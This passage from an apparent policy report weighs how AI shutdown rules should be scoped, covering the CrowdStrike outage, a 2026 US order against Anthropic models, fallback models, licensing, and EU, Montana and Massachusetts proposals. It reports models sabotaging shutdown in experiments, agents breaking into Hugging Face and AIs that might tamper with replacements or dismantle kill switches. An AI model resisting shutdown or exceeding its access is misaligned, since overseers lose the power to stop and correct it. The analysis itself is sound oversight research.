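The best-measured example of such harm is an accident. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. The software had received 20 values but tried to read a 21st, from memory it should not have touched. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole computer. Many computers restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but millions of computers had already loaded it.

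| Effect | Size |
|---|---|
| Devices | About 8.5 million, by Microsoft's estimate |
| Air travel | More than 5,000 flights cancelled worldwide on the first day; Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 over five days and put its loss at $500 million |
| Hospitals | Detectable disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals that researchers in San Diego examined |
| Losses | $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, by the insurance firm Parametrix's estimate, including $1.94 billion in health care and $1.15 billion in banking |
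| Recovery | About 97 per cent of the Windows machines running Falcon back online after six days, and about 99 per cent after ten, according to CrowdStrike |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the world's Windows computers crashed in the CrowdStrike outage, but the losses were large because CrowdStrike sells mainly to big organisations, whose computers do work such as checking in passengers and calling up patients' scans. The harm from an ordered shutdown would likewise depend more on what the stopped machines were doing than on how many there were.

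In some ways a shutdown order should do less damage than the CrowdStrike outage. Officials can give notice, and staff can stop the servers in a sensible sequence. Restarting is also easier, because data centre staff can restart thousands of servers from a console, whereas technicians had to visit many of the crashed computers, start each one in a recovery mode and delete a file. CrowdStrike's update disabled the computers on people's desks, while closing a data centre would leave those running but cut them off from the services they rely on.

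A shutdown order could stop computers for much longer than an accident would, because engineers would have to wait until officials were satisfied that the danger was over, rather than restarting each computer as soon as they had repaired it. The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lasted 18 days. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the government let some vetted users back on to Mythos 5 after two weeks and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks it hurt the people who defend against them.

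Those customers could at least turn to other models. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a model's sudden disappearance could disrupt the work built around it. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to suffer most, because large ones can afford several models while small ones tend to depend on the same few.

Dependence on powerful computers also makes them harder to shut down. If closing a data centre would stop ambulances from being sent out, officials will hesitate to close it, and everyone who relies on the suspect system will have a reason to oppose the order. Officials may then be unwilling to shut down the AI systems that people most need to be able to stop.

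### Keeping a weaker system ready

Hospitals keep generators because a power cut would otherwise kill patients. Aaron Scher, who later worked on MIRI's draft treaty, has proposed that regulators require something similar of companies that provide AI services. The company would prepare a safe fallback for each important use, so that people could stop a dangerous model without stopping the work it was doing. In outline, the proposal works like this:

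1. The provider identifies the tasks that could not stop without serious harm, and how long each could be interrupted. A tutoring program can wait a day, but a system that controls delicate machinery may not be able to wait a second.
2. For each task, the provider chooses a replacement. This might be an older and weaker AI model that people have more reason to trust, or ordinary software, or human staff.
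3. The provider and its customers test the change in advance, including any rewording of instructions that the older model needs.
4. Somebody finds a threat that justifies the change, such as copies of a model working together to escape, or a trick that makes many copies misbehave.
5. The provider notifies its customers and sends their requests to the replacement, while both take extra precautions.
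6. Once people have stopped the threat, understood it and repaired the model, the provider switches back.

In Scher's example, a company relies on GPT-5 to watch its network for intruders, and OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are plotting an attack. OpenAI immediately sends the company's requests to GPT-4 instead and starts treating requests as attempted manipulation more readily. The company calls in human security experts to supplement the weaker model.

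Keeping a replacement ready costs money. If the replacement is Llama 3.1 405B on a server with eight H100s, each rented for $2.50 an hour, the server costs about $175,000 a year, even if nobody uses it. At a tenth of its maximum speed, it could serve about 195 people at once, at ten tokens a second each. A provider with 100,000 critical users online at the same time would need about 513 servers, costing about $90 million a year. That is 18 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but only about 0.2 per cent for one with $50 billion. A hospital could use a smaller replacement, keeping a copy of gpt-oss-120B ready on one H100 for about $22,000 a year.

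A shutdown order costs less to prepare for if it stops a model but leaves its chips running, because the provider can run a fallback model on those chips and may not need idle servers. A server that reads five gigabytes a second from its disks could load Llama 3.1 405B in about 80 seconds, so only tasks that can't wait that long need a model already loaded. If officials cut the power to the whole building, the fallback must run somewhere else, and the provider has to pay for spare capacity there.

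Scher says he had thought about the idea for only about 15 hours, and some hard problems remain open. A trick that works on the strong model may also work on the weak one. If AI systems become untrustworthy gradually, the last model that people trust may be several generations old and much worse at the job. An AI that wanted to avoid being replaced might also tamper with its replacement, so the two may have to run on separate systems. Testing all this could easily cost more than the chips. Safe fallback is still the best reply to the problem of dependence, because it makes a shutdown less harmful and so makes officials more willing to order one.

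Cutting power to a data centre to stop one computer would also shut down the computers its other customers use. Hospital records and bank payments need backups elsewhere, whether or not the building contains AI. Large organisations often have these already because data centres can flood or catch fire, but a small clinic may not.

### A switch that attackers could use

NVIDIA objected in a 2025 statement by its chief security officer, David Reber, that kill switches would help hackers and hostile states. Reber said the wrong people eventually get access to any back door. He did not consider optional tools for tracking or wiping a lost phone a precedent for a control in the chip that its owner can't refuse. He compared a chip with such a control to a car whose dealer keeps a remote for the parking brake.

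His example was the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 for encrypting phone calls. Officials with the right keys could decrypt the calls. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the encryption while blocking officials' access, and the government later abandoned the chip.

Designers of chip controls answer that they are not proposing a secret back door. The Center for a New American Security's proposal for operating licences uses a published mechanism, which buyers would know about and which doesn't have to reveal what a chip is computing. That fairly distinguishes it from Clipper, which existed to let outsiders read people's conversations. Someone who took over a licensing system could stop the chips, but this would not by itself give them access to the data on those chips.

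Petrie's offline licensing also removes the most obvious route for an attacker, because the chip needs no connection that a stranger could use to send a stop order. A thief with the regulator's key could keep forbidden chips running but could not cancel licences that owners had already installed. The designers of the separate checking processor would let several parties inspect its design, so nobody has to trust the manufacturer.

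None of these replies deals with mistakes. CrowdStrike's update was authentic, and no attacker was involved. Renewable permissions have also failed by accident. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson equipment cut off mobile data for about 32 million O2 users in Britain. A licensing system for chips would need the same kind of certificate. If a regulator's computer failed to issue new licences in time, every covered chip could stop at once.

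There are ordinary precautions against this. A regulator can send new software to a few data centres before the rest, give chips expiry dates spread over several weeks, and let a chip run for a short grace period after its licence ends. Each data centre can also have its own key, so that one theft doesn't affect them all. (Spreading keys among several holders, or lengthening the grace period, brings the same trade-offs as with robot fleets.)

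Critics disagree about how bad the remaining risk is. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that mandatory controls could create new weaknesses throughout the digital economy. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further in its title. That claim seems too strong for a mechanism that stops models on a few companies' servers, but it would be more plausible if the same mechanism could stop the computers that run air traffic control.

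The agents themselves could also attack a switch. The Indian Express (2026) suggests that future systems could share information on improvised message boards, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did, and learn together how to dismantle a switch. A switch outside the computers they can reach would be much harder for them to attack. Engineers keep a robot's stop circuit separate from its main processor for the same reason.

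### Who may give the order

Even a secure switch can be misused by the person entitled to press it. Klaassen and Frazier complain that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who decides to use the switch and when that would be justified. They also note a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. A frightened public may push officials to act before the evidence is clear.

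The June order shows that the government can act with little process. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5.21 p.m. on a Friday and withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it most likely relied on export control rules, which let it impose an immediate licence requirement on a company by letter, without consulting the public first. The government had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented.

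It is doubtful that export controls fit this case. A model's parameters are plainly technology that someone could export, but customers who send questions to Anthropic's servers never receive the parameters. Some answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon, but that would be a better reason to block those answers than to block every foreigner. Export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on American servers. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

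The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and which were also present in other companies' public models. Outsiders could not tell who was right. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the government had published no threshold or technical finding and had provided no independent review.

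The Pentagon's history with Anthropic made the June order harder to trust. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that the Pentagon had earlier tried to blacklist the company, and that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for its speech. The Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the June order. This doesn't prove the order was a punishment, but without a published standard for shutdowns, officials have room to punish a company, and even a justified order looks like retaliation.

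Two later proposals would set clearer rules, though neither is law. One is the AI Kill Switch Act, and the other is a set of recommendations from experts whom Governor Newsom brought together in the autumn of 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the recommendations would let California halt a model when its developer refuses to contain it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives the conditions.

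| | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act (draft) | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
| On what evidence | No published standard | A "covered incident" | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control |
| What appeal | None stated in public | The Secretary within 48 hours, a federal appeals court within 60 days | A court, which can suspend the order while it considers the case |

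California's version also requires officials to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and to cancel the order once the danger has passed. Licensed auditors would have access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. Such findings might have settled the factual dispute in June. The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 48 hours.

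An appeal helps only if it is decided before the harm is done. Anthropic cooperated with the government instead of suing, and the order ended after 18 days, within the 60 days that the federal draft allows just for filing a petition. A small company might not survive a stoppage of that length. Letting a judge temporarily suspend an order protects companies better, though a judge who does so mistakenly could let a dangerous model run.

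It is also hard to decide how strong the evidence must be. Suppose that stopping a model costs $1 billion and that stopping a dangerous one prevents $100 billion of damage. Officials should then act whenever the chance of danger is above one per cent. But if they acted at that threshold, they would stop 99 harmless models for every dangerous one, and no court would call a one per cent chance compelling evidence. Safe fallback makes this conflict worse in one respect, because cutting the cost of a stoppage to $100 million lowers the threshold to 0.1 per cent.

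A law can reduce the conflict by requiring less evidence for milder measures. Lieu, the sponsor of the federal bill, describes its design as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do." Suspicion might justify slowing a model or blocking its internet access for a day, while a complete shutdown would require much stronger evidence. *CyberScoop*'s contributor thinks the bill still gives the federal cybersecurity agency far too much discretion. The draft's broad definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" supports that criticism.

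### The right to compute

Some American legislators want to limit in advance how governments can restrict computing. Montana enacted the first such law, the Right to Compute Act, in April 2025. The act requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. It bases this requirement on the rights to property and free expression. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has adopted a version for other states to copy.

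The act's definition of computational resources is very wide. It includes hardware, software, networks, algorithms and sensors, so on a plain reading it protects a robot's computer as well as a desktop. It defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means, and gives examples that include preventing fraud and dealing with nuisances from data centres. (Its provisions on infrastructure controlled by AI bear on the choice of a middle scope.)

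Montana's act wouldn't necessarily forbid a shutdown rule. A stop button that only the owner can use hardly restricts the owner. Requiring a renewable permission in every gaming computer would restrict owners more, and the state would struggle to show that a rule covering millions of harmless machines was narrowly tailored. A duty on a few large data centres to prepare for emergencies would be much more likely to pass that test. The act also can't override valid federal law, and Montana's legislature can amend it.

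*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) makes a broader argument against controlling computing. Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI models. He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe against every misuse, just as nobody can do so for a pen or a computer. A government that insists on safety must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service. The few people with full access would then have a great advantage over everyone else. Others would try to join them or steal the model, and the imbalance could become large enough to destroy a free society.

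Howard also thinks that half measures would fail, because gamers around the world could link their computers over the internet to train a model. An effective rule would therefore have to cover personal computers. He quotes Yo Shavit, a researcher on the verification of AI rules, who wrote that enforcing such rules on every chip would mean policing citizens' use of their own computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Shavit saw this as a reason to concentrate on large numbers of data-centre chips, but Howard thinks any serious rule would eventually require this policing.

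His argument was about licences to develop models. It applies only partly to shutdown rules, because a duty to be able to stop a model doesn't prevent anyone from training, owning or publishing one. If the duty binds only the largest companies, it burdens those who already have the most power. But whoever controls the switch also gains power, and would gain an extraordinary amount under a rule that covered everyone's chips.

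OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which weakens another of Howard's claims, that developing a model can't do harm because a model is harmless until somebody uses it. Howard could reasonably reply that testing a model with access to real computers is a form of use, but then a rule about use would have to apply inside the laboratory, before there are any customers.

### Across borders

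A shutdown order can easily affect people who have no say in the government that gave it. In June, businesses outside the United States lost models they had built their work around, as Kohli (2026) complained from India in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*. To many people abroad, this looked like proof that Washington could turn off their technology at will. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, accepts that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate but says that nobody should read it as a deliberate kill switch against Europe. The models stopped for Americans as well, which supports him. But European customers still lost them, and a government planning for emergencies has to consider what another government can do as well as what it intends.

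Better checks on users' nationality would have kept the June order from stopping the models for everyone. But such checks would require users to prove their nationality before asking a model a question, and the company would have to keep their documents safe. An order based on what users are doing, or on a dangerous ability of the model, would not require these checks.

How far an order reaches depends on where the owner and the computers are:

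- If a foreign company owns a data centre inside the country, police can enter the building. The company and its customers at home then suffer from an order that they may have no standing to challenge.
- If a domestic company has a data centre abroad, its own government can order it to stop the servers remotely. The host country may forbid this, for example because its hospitals use them. American law already takes a similar approach to information. Since 2018 the CLOUD Act has required American providers to hand over data under a valid warrant wherever they store it, and foreign governments have resented that.
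- If a foreign company runs its own computers abroad, a government has no direct means of stopping them. It can ask the other government, block the connection at its own border or refuse to supply more chips.

If AI chips needed renewable licences to run, an American regulator could disable most of the fastest ones anywhere in the world, because American companies design them. But few governments want to depend on hardware that Washington could disable. Chinese regulators were already encouraging Chinese companies to buy domestic chips in 2025. If other countries also looked for another supplier, the licences would gradually cover fewer of the chips they were meant to control.

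Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) doubt that US export controls can stop advanced AI from spreading, but think the United States can regulate AI at home without stifling competition. An agent that can change models could exploit differences between countries. If no American model were available, it could switch to a Chinese one, as the law professor Thinh Nguyen points out in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*.

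The same difficulty arises between American states. If California halted a model, users in Montana would lose it too, and Montana's Right to Compute Act couldn't restore it. Some members of Congress want one national rule instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred states from adding certain duties for AI developers. Lieu's bill would let states exceed the federal minimum, so a company might have to answer to several authorities with different standards of evidence.

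An agreement between governments is the best response to these problems, but it takes years to negotiate, and some states may refuse to join. Until then, a country can partly protect itself. It can require its hospitals and power companies to keep a fallback that no foreign government can stop. It can also agree with its allies that each will warn the others before halting a service they depend on, so that customers have time to switch to an alternative.

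### Which costs depend most on scope

The table ranks the harms by how much they decrease when a rule covers only the largest AI data centres instead of every powerful computer.

| Cost | Every powerful computer | Only the largest AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Individuals and small firms could lose the use of their own machines | Hardly any individual owns a covered machine |
| Security | One flaw could stop millions of scattered computers | Fewer sites, with staff who can repair them |
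| Dependence | Almost any service could stop | Services that use those buildings or the models in them |
| Borders | Owners and customers in nearly every country | Fewer owners, but still customers in nearly every country |
| Abuse of power | Officials could stop almost anyone | Officials could still single out a company |

The harm to liberty depends most on which computers the rules cover. Individuals don't own 10,000 H100s, so a high threshold removes nearly all the intrusion into private life. Customers might still lose a service, but they would keep their computers. A high threshold also removes much of the security risk, because the covered machines are in guarded buildings whose staff could restart them after a mistake. The remaining risk is serious, since each building is a valuable target.

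A shutdown rule that covers only a few computers can still affect many people who depend on them. Michael Vermeer told USA Today that stopping a single data centre could be "trivially easy", but he was referring to the technical task, and the effect on customers may be serious. A data centre that trains new models can close with little immediate harm to the public, but one that serves a popular model to hospitals can't, even if it is the only one the rule covers.

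Narrowing the rule hardly changes the difficulty with borders, because the largest data centres also have customers all over the world. The risk of abuse of power depends least on the rule's scope. A narrow rule may even make abuse easier in one way, because an official who can stop only five companies will know each company and its politics.

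## Is there a workable scope between robots and all powerful computers?

A rule that covers only robots leaves out grid software and software agents, while a rule that covers every powerful computer can shut down a hospital's records system along with a dangerous model. Legislators could avoid both problems by basing the rule on what people use an AI system for, what it controls, what somebody does with a machine, or whether software can command dangerous equipment. The European Union, Montana and Massachusetts have each drafted a text around one of these criteria, but only the European text still requires a built-in way to stop the system.

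### What people use the system for

The EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them. Under Article 14, the person overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, so the duty can apply to a program on a server as well as to a robot.

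A system can be high-risk in two ways:

- **It has a listed use.** The list includes choosing job applicants, grading students, deciding on credit or public benefits, policing, border control, and safety components of critical infrastructure. A system with a listed use can still escape if it does only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk.
- **It is part of a regulated product.** This covers AI that performs a safety function in a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that an outside body has to assess under EU law.

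No company has to fit an Article 14 stop yet. The duty for listed uses was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law took effect a few days earlier and postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Systems already on the market when the duty starts are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, so older grid software could go without a stop for years.

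This scope covers the five test cases unevenly. The list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, and the Act's definition covers components whose failure would endanger people, which fits software that opens circuit breakers. But the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it without being necessary for it to run, such as one that monitors water pressure. A utility could therefore argue that the software running its grid isn't a safety component.

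Warehouse software is high-risk if it assigns tasks to human workers according to their behaviour, but the list does not cover assigning tasks to wheeled machines. Whether a humanoid is high-risk depends on its job and on how EU product law classifies it. The software agent is high-risk if a company uses it to screen job applicants, but not if it only writes code and pays bills. Someone who runs a model at home for purely personal purposes has no duties under the Act. The Act also excludes most testing before a product reaches the market, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face.

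A general-purpose agent can also become high-risk after its developer has sold it. Suppose a bank uses such an agent to decide who gets a loan. The bank has changed the agent's purpose, so it becomes the legal "provider" and must provide a way to stop it, even though another company runs the model. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the duty can move to the party less able to stop the system. The bank could still disconnect the agent from its accounts, but that would protect only its own customers.

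Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, also objects that Article 14 doesn't settle who may order a halt or on what evidence. Organisations that use a high-risk system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. National regulators can have a risky system withdrawn or disabled, normally after giving the company up to 15 working days to correct the problem. But no public authority may operate the stop button itself. This arrangement is reasonable for software that ranks job applicants, where a three-week delay rarely endangers lives, but it is poorly suited to an emergency on a power grid.

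### What the system controls

Montana's Right to Compute Act limits the state's power to restrict people's computers, but it began as a bill that included a shutdown duty. Daniel Zolnikov's bill reached the state senate on 24 January 2025. The title of the Montana Legislature's *An Act Generally Revising Laws Related to Technology* (2025) provided for "shutdown capabilities" for critical infrastructure under AI control. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)*, the duty would have applied to private companies that use AI to manage such infrastructure.

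MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* quotes the clause, which would have required the company using the AI to have the "capability to disable the artificial intelligence system's control over the infrastructure" and to return to human control within a reasonable time.

Legislators replaced the shutdown duty with a duty to write a risk management policy, and the Montana Legislature's amended print shows the new wording beside the old. The governor signed the act on 16 April. The Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the act under a title that refers to required shutdowns, so readers can easily assume that the duty remains.

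The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the policy to be reasonable and the company to consider the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. As Perez notes, that framework calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate AI systems. But a company only has to consider the framework, so it could decide against a shutdown mechanism and perhaps still comply. The act also requires the company to develop the policy after deploying the system, when the AI may already be running the facility.

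The deleted clause suited infrastructure better than an ordinary kill switch because it would have ended the AI's control but left the facility running. On a power grid, electricity would keep flowing while engineers took over, much as Ukrainian crews closed breakers by hand after the 2015 attack. This works only if the company still employs people who know how to run the grid without AI and practise doing it.

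The clause was vague about time. An hour may be reasonable for a reservoir that fills slowly, but far too long for software that is opening breakers across a city. A better clause would set a time for each kind of facility and require drills, as Alex Sobel's amendment in the British Parliament would have done for data centres.

A scope based on control of critical infrastructure covers the grid software however little compute it uses. It excludes the humanoid and the warehouse fleet, because a house or warehouse is not normally critical infrastructure. It also excludes a software agent that doesn't control a facility. Adding this scope to a robots-only rule would fill one large gap with little extra work, since utilities are few and regulators already inspect them.

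### What somebody does with the machine

Massachusetts legislators have tried to ban particular acts. The Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), known as the Responsible Robotics Act or H.5444, would make it a crime to:

- make, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robot that carries a weapon
- use a robot to threaten a crime or criminally harass someone
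- use a robot to physically restrain someone, or try to

A first conviction for the weapons offence would mean at least 18 months in custody. Victims of any of these offences could sue for damages or ask a court to order the conduct to stop. The bill defines a robotic device as one that moves and operates at a distance from its operator by following commands, responding to sensor data, or both. This definition therefore covers a drone that a person steers by remote control, which ISO's definition of a robot would leave out.

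The bill exempts the US military, the Massachusetts National Guard and defence contractors. Police could use armed robots to dispose of bombs, or to destroy property when somebody faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general could grant waivers for education, entertainment and research into preventing the arming of robots.

The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, according to Ron Mariano's *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). In June the Senate's Ways and Means Committee was reviewing it, the last step reported in *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) by the law firm Mintz. The formal session was due to end on 31 July, and Mintz thought legislators might instead add the robot bans to an economic development bill. The Senate passed its version of that bill, with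 safeguards against AI catastrophes, on 23 July, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026). That vote alone did not make the bill law.

H.5444 contains no shutdown requirement. It doesn't need one for weapons, because it would ban armed robots even if they had a perfect stop button. The ban is also easy to obey and enforce. Six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, pledged in 2022 not to weaponise their products, and Boston Dynamics supported the Senate's companion bill in 2025. But Governor Newsom vetoed a similar California bill in 2024 because he thought it would prevent useful police work, so whether such a ban becomes law may depend on its exceptions.

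The other offences fit autonomous machines less well because they require a person to use the robot "knowingly". If a humanoid's software decides to hold somebody down and its owner had no idea it would, the owner has probably committed no offence. This is the gap in responsibility that Calo expected unpredicted behaviour to create. But a nurse who has a robot hold a confused patient in bed might commit an offence, because the bill has no medical exception. A stop button would help the victim in both cases.

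A rule about dangerous acts can cover more than robots. Under a South Korean law that Perez describes, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown of AI technology or services when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The law covers servers as well as robots. But the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an official could request an emergency shutdown from a company that never built the function.

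Act-based rules therefore work best alongside a rule about equipment, because they can specify when officials should use a shutdown switch but don't by themselves ensure that anyone has fitted one.

### What past incidents lacked

Drafters choosing a scope want to know whether dangerous systems usually lack a shutdown switch or lack someone with the right to use it. Perez looked for an answer in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. Perez's draft of 4 October 2026 uses the 1,480 incidents recorded by May. Perez set aside 80 to develop the coding rules, examined the other 1,400, and excluded 187 of those because AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

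For each incident, Perez asked what had stopped the system and, if nothing had, whether anything could have. Perez counted a stop as available if someone could have activated it by pressing a switch or using a legal power. If a stop was possible in principle but nobody could have activated it at the time, Perez recorded whether the technology or the legal authority was missing.

| What happened | Incidents | Share of 1,213 |
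|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| No usable stop: legal authority was missing | 506 | 42% |
| No usable stop: technology was missing | 126 | 10% |

About 80 per cent of the incidents were not stopped, but only 52 per cent had no usable means of stopping them. Of the 632 incidents in that smaller group, 80 per cent lacked the legal authority for a stop and 20 per cent lacked the technology. Only 32 of the 241 stops that did happen were built-in technical stops. Companies, courts, regulators and internet platforms carried out the rest.

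The pattern reverses for physical harm. Among incidents of physical harm with no usable way to stop the system, 51 lacked the technology and 13 lacked the legal authority. For systems that act over many steps with little supervision, such as driverless cars, the figures were 30 and five. This suggests that a law should require shutdown switches on machines that can injure people, and settle who may order the shutdown of other software.

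#### How far to trust the figures

Perez had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code every incident separately. They agreed about 80 per cent of the time on what had stopped the system, but only about 60 per cent of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements personally or by rules registered before that step, and most of the tie-breaking went against Perez's own argument. The procedure was careful, but when Perez checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, five needed correcting, so agreement doesn't guarantee that the models were right.

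The finding about legal authority depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez decided in advance to classify harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as lacking a legal remedy rather than a technology. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Without those cases, the share lacking legal authority falls from 80 to 67 per cent. If they were classified as lacking technology instead, because nobody can reliably filter such content in advance, the share would fall to 41 per cent. Perez tests a narrower change, which affects 78 cases, and gets 68 per cent.

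The database also records harms, so it leaves out most cases where someone stopped a system before it did harm. The 80 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that four out of five dangerous AI systems can't be stopped. The incidents were mostly about information, and only 120 involved systems with a high degree of autonomy. The Hugging Face attack happened too late to be included in the sample.

"Missing technology" doesn't always mean a missing switch, either. One of Perez's examples is a Tesla that drove under a lorry in 2016 while its Autopilot was on. The car had brakes but no way to recognise the lorry in time, so a compulsory cut-off would not have saved the driver. Of the 51 physical harms involving missing technology, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, which mostly gave harmful medical advice or contributed to self-harm. A motor relay could not have prevented those. The study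 is good evidence that different harms need different remedies, but it is weak evidence for how many injuries a shutdown rule would prevent.

### A cut-off between software and dangerous equipment

A fourth scope would require an independent cut-off wherever software commands equipment that can seriously hurt people. Perez proposes something close to this. The supplier of physical equipment that an AI agent controls would have to fit a clearly marked manual control, so that anyone present could start a safe stop without a password or training. Adding a stop at the AI service for the largest models would extend the rule to agents with no equipment. In practice, the combined rule could work like this:

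1. The law covers equipment according to the harm it could do if it received the wrong command. The intelligence of the software doesn't matter.
2. The supplier or operator fits a cut-off that the commanding software can't disable. On a robot, it is the relay that cuts power to the motors. In a substation, it is a switch that blocks commands from the software and gives control of the breakers to staff.
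3. The supplier states what the equipment will do after the cut-off, and an inspector tests it.
4. Separately, companies that run the largest AI models must be able to stop their own services, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require.

The cut-off at the equipment works whichever model is giving the commands. It would stop a robot even if the model were stolen, foreign or running on a home computer, cases that an order to an AI company could miss. It also leaves the data centre running, which avoids most of the harm to the data centre's other customers. Its main precedent outside robotics is the monitor that overrides a traffic-light computer when the signals conflict.

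The cut-off has to be independent because an AI model may not obey an instruction to stop. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even though the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. Most models became more likely to resist when the researchers put that instruction in the model's standing instructions, which are supposed to take priority over a user's requests. These tests were artificial, but in a more realistic one that Perez also cites, models resisted shutdown about 16 per cent of the time, which would still be far too often for a machine that can crush someone.

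A model's output does nothing until an ordinary program carries it out. Perez uses this to argue that people can stop an agent by cancelling its passwords or cutting its connections, whatever the model outputs. An equipment cut-off applies the same idea at the last connection before physical harm could occur.

#### Where the boundary is difficult

"Dangerous equipment" needs a definition. A law could list types of equipment, which would give suppliers certainty but leave out new inventions. Or it could cover anything that could kill or seriously injure someone, which might include kitchen ovens and garage doors. Many of these already have a manual switch, so the broader definition would often require little change. For a pacemaker, the cut-off should block outside commands and keep the device running.

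Devices that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. Suppose one company's software controls 100,000 car chargers that each draw seven kilowatts. Turning them all on at once would add 700 megawatts to the grid's load, about the output of a large power station. A rule that applied only to individual chargers would not address this risk. The law should therefore also apply to a central service that commands many devices, and require a way to disconnect it from all of them. The same reasoning applies to the solar inverters that American agencies worry about.

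Perez's idea that anyone present should be able to stop the equipment works for a robot in a shop, but not for a substation, where a vandal could black out a district. People may also fail to use a stop button that is obvious and open to everyone. On 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Perez recounts that passengers walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. An employee eventually stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. Because a manual control depends on someone recognising the danger and deciding to act, a connection rule should include automatic stops where sensors can detect the danger.

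Some harms involve no equipment that people could disconnect. An agent may empty a bank account, delete records or pay a person to commit a crime. Perez suggests delaying when certain actions become irreversible. A bank could hold a large transfer before settling it, and a storage company could keep deleted files recoverable. These delays give people time to stop the agent, but they have to be short for urgent payments and don't help with information that an agent has already published.

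The stop at the AI service would help with such agents. The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission a related power to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But this power concerns a model's availability on the market and isn't an emergency procedure for stopping a particular agent within minutes.

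### The test cases under six scopes

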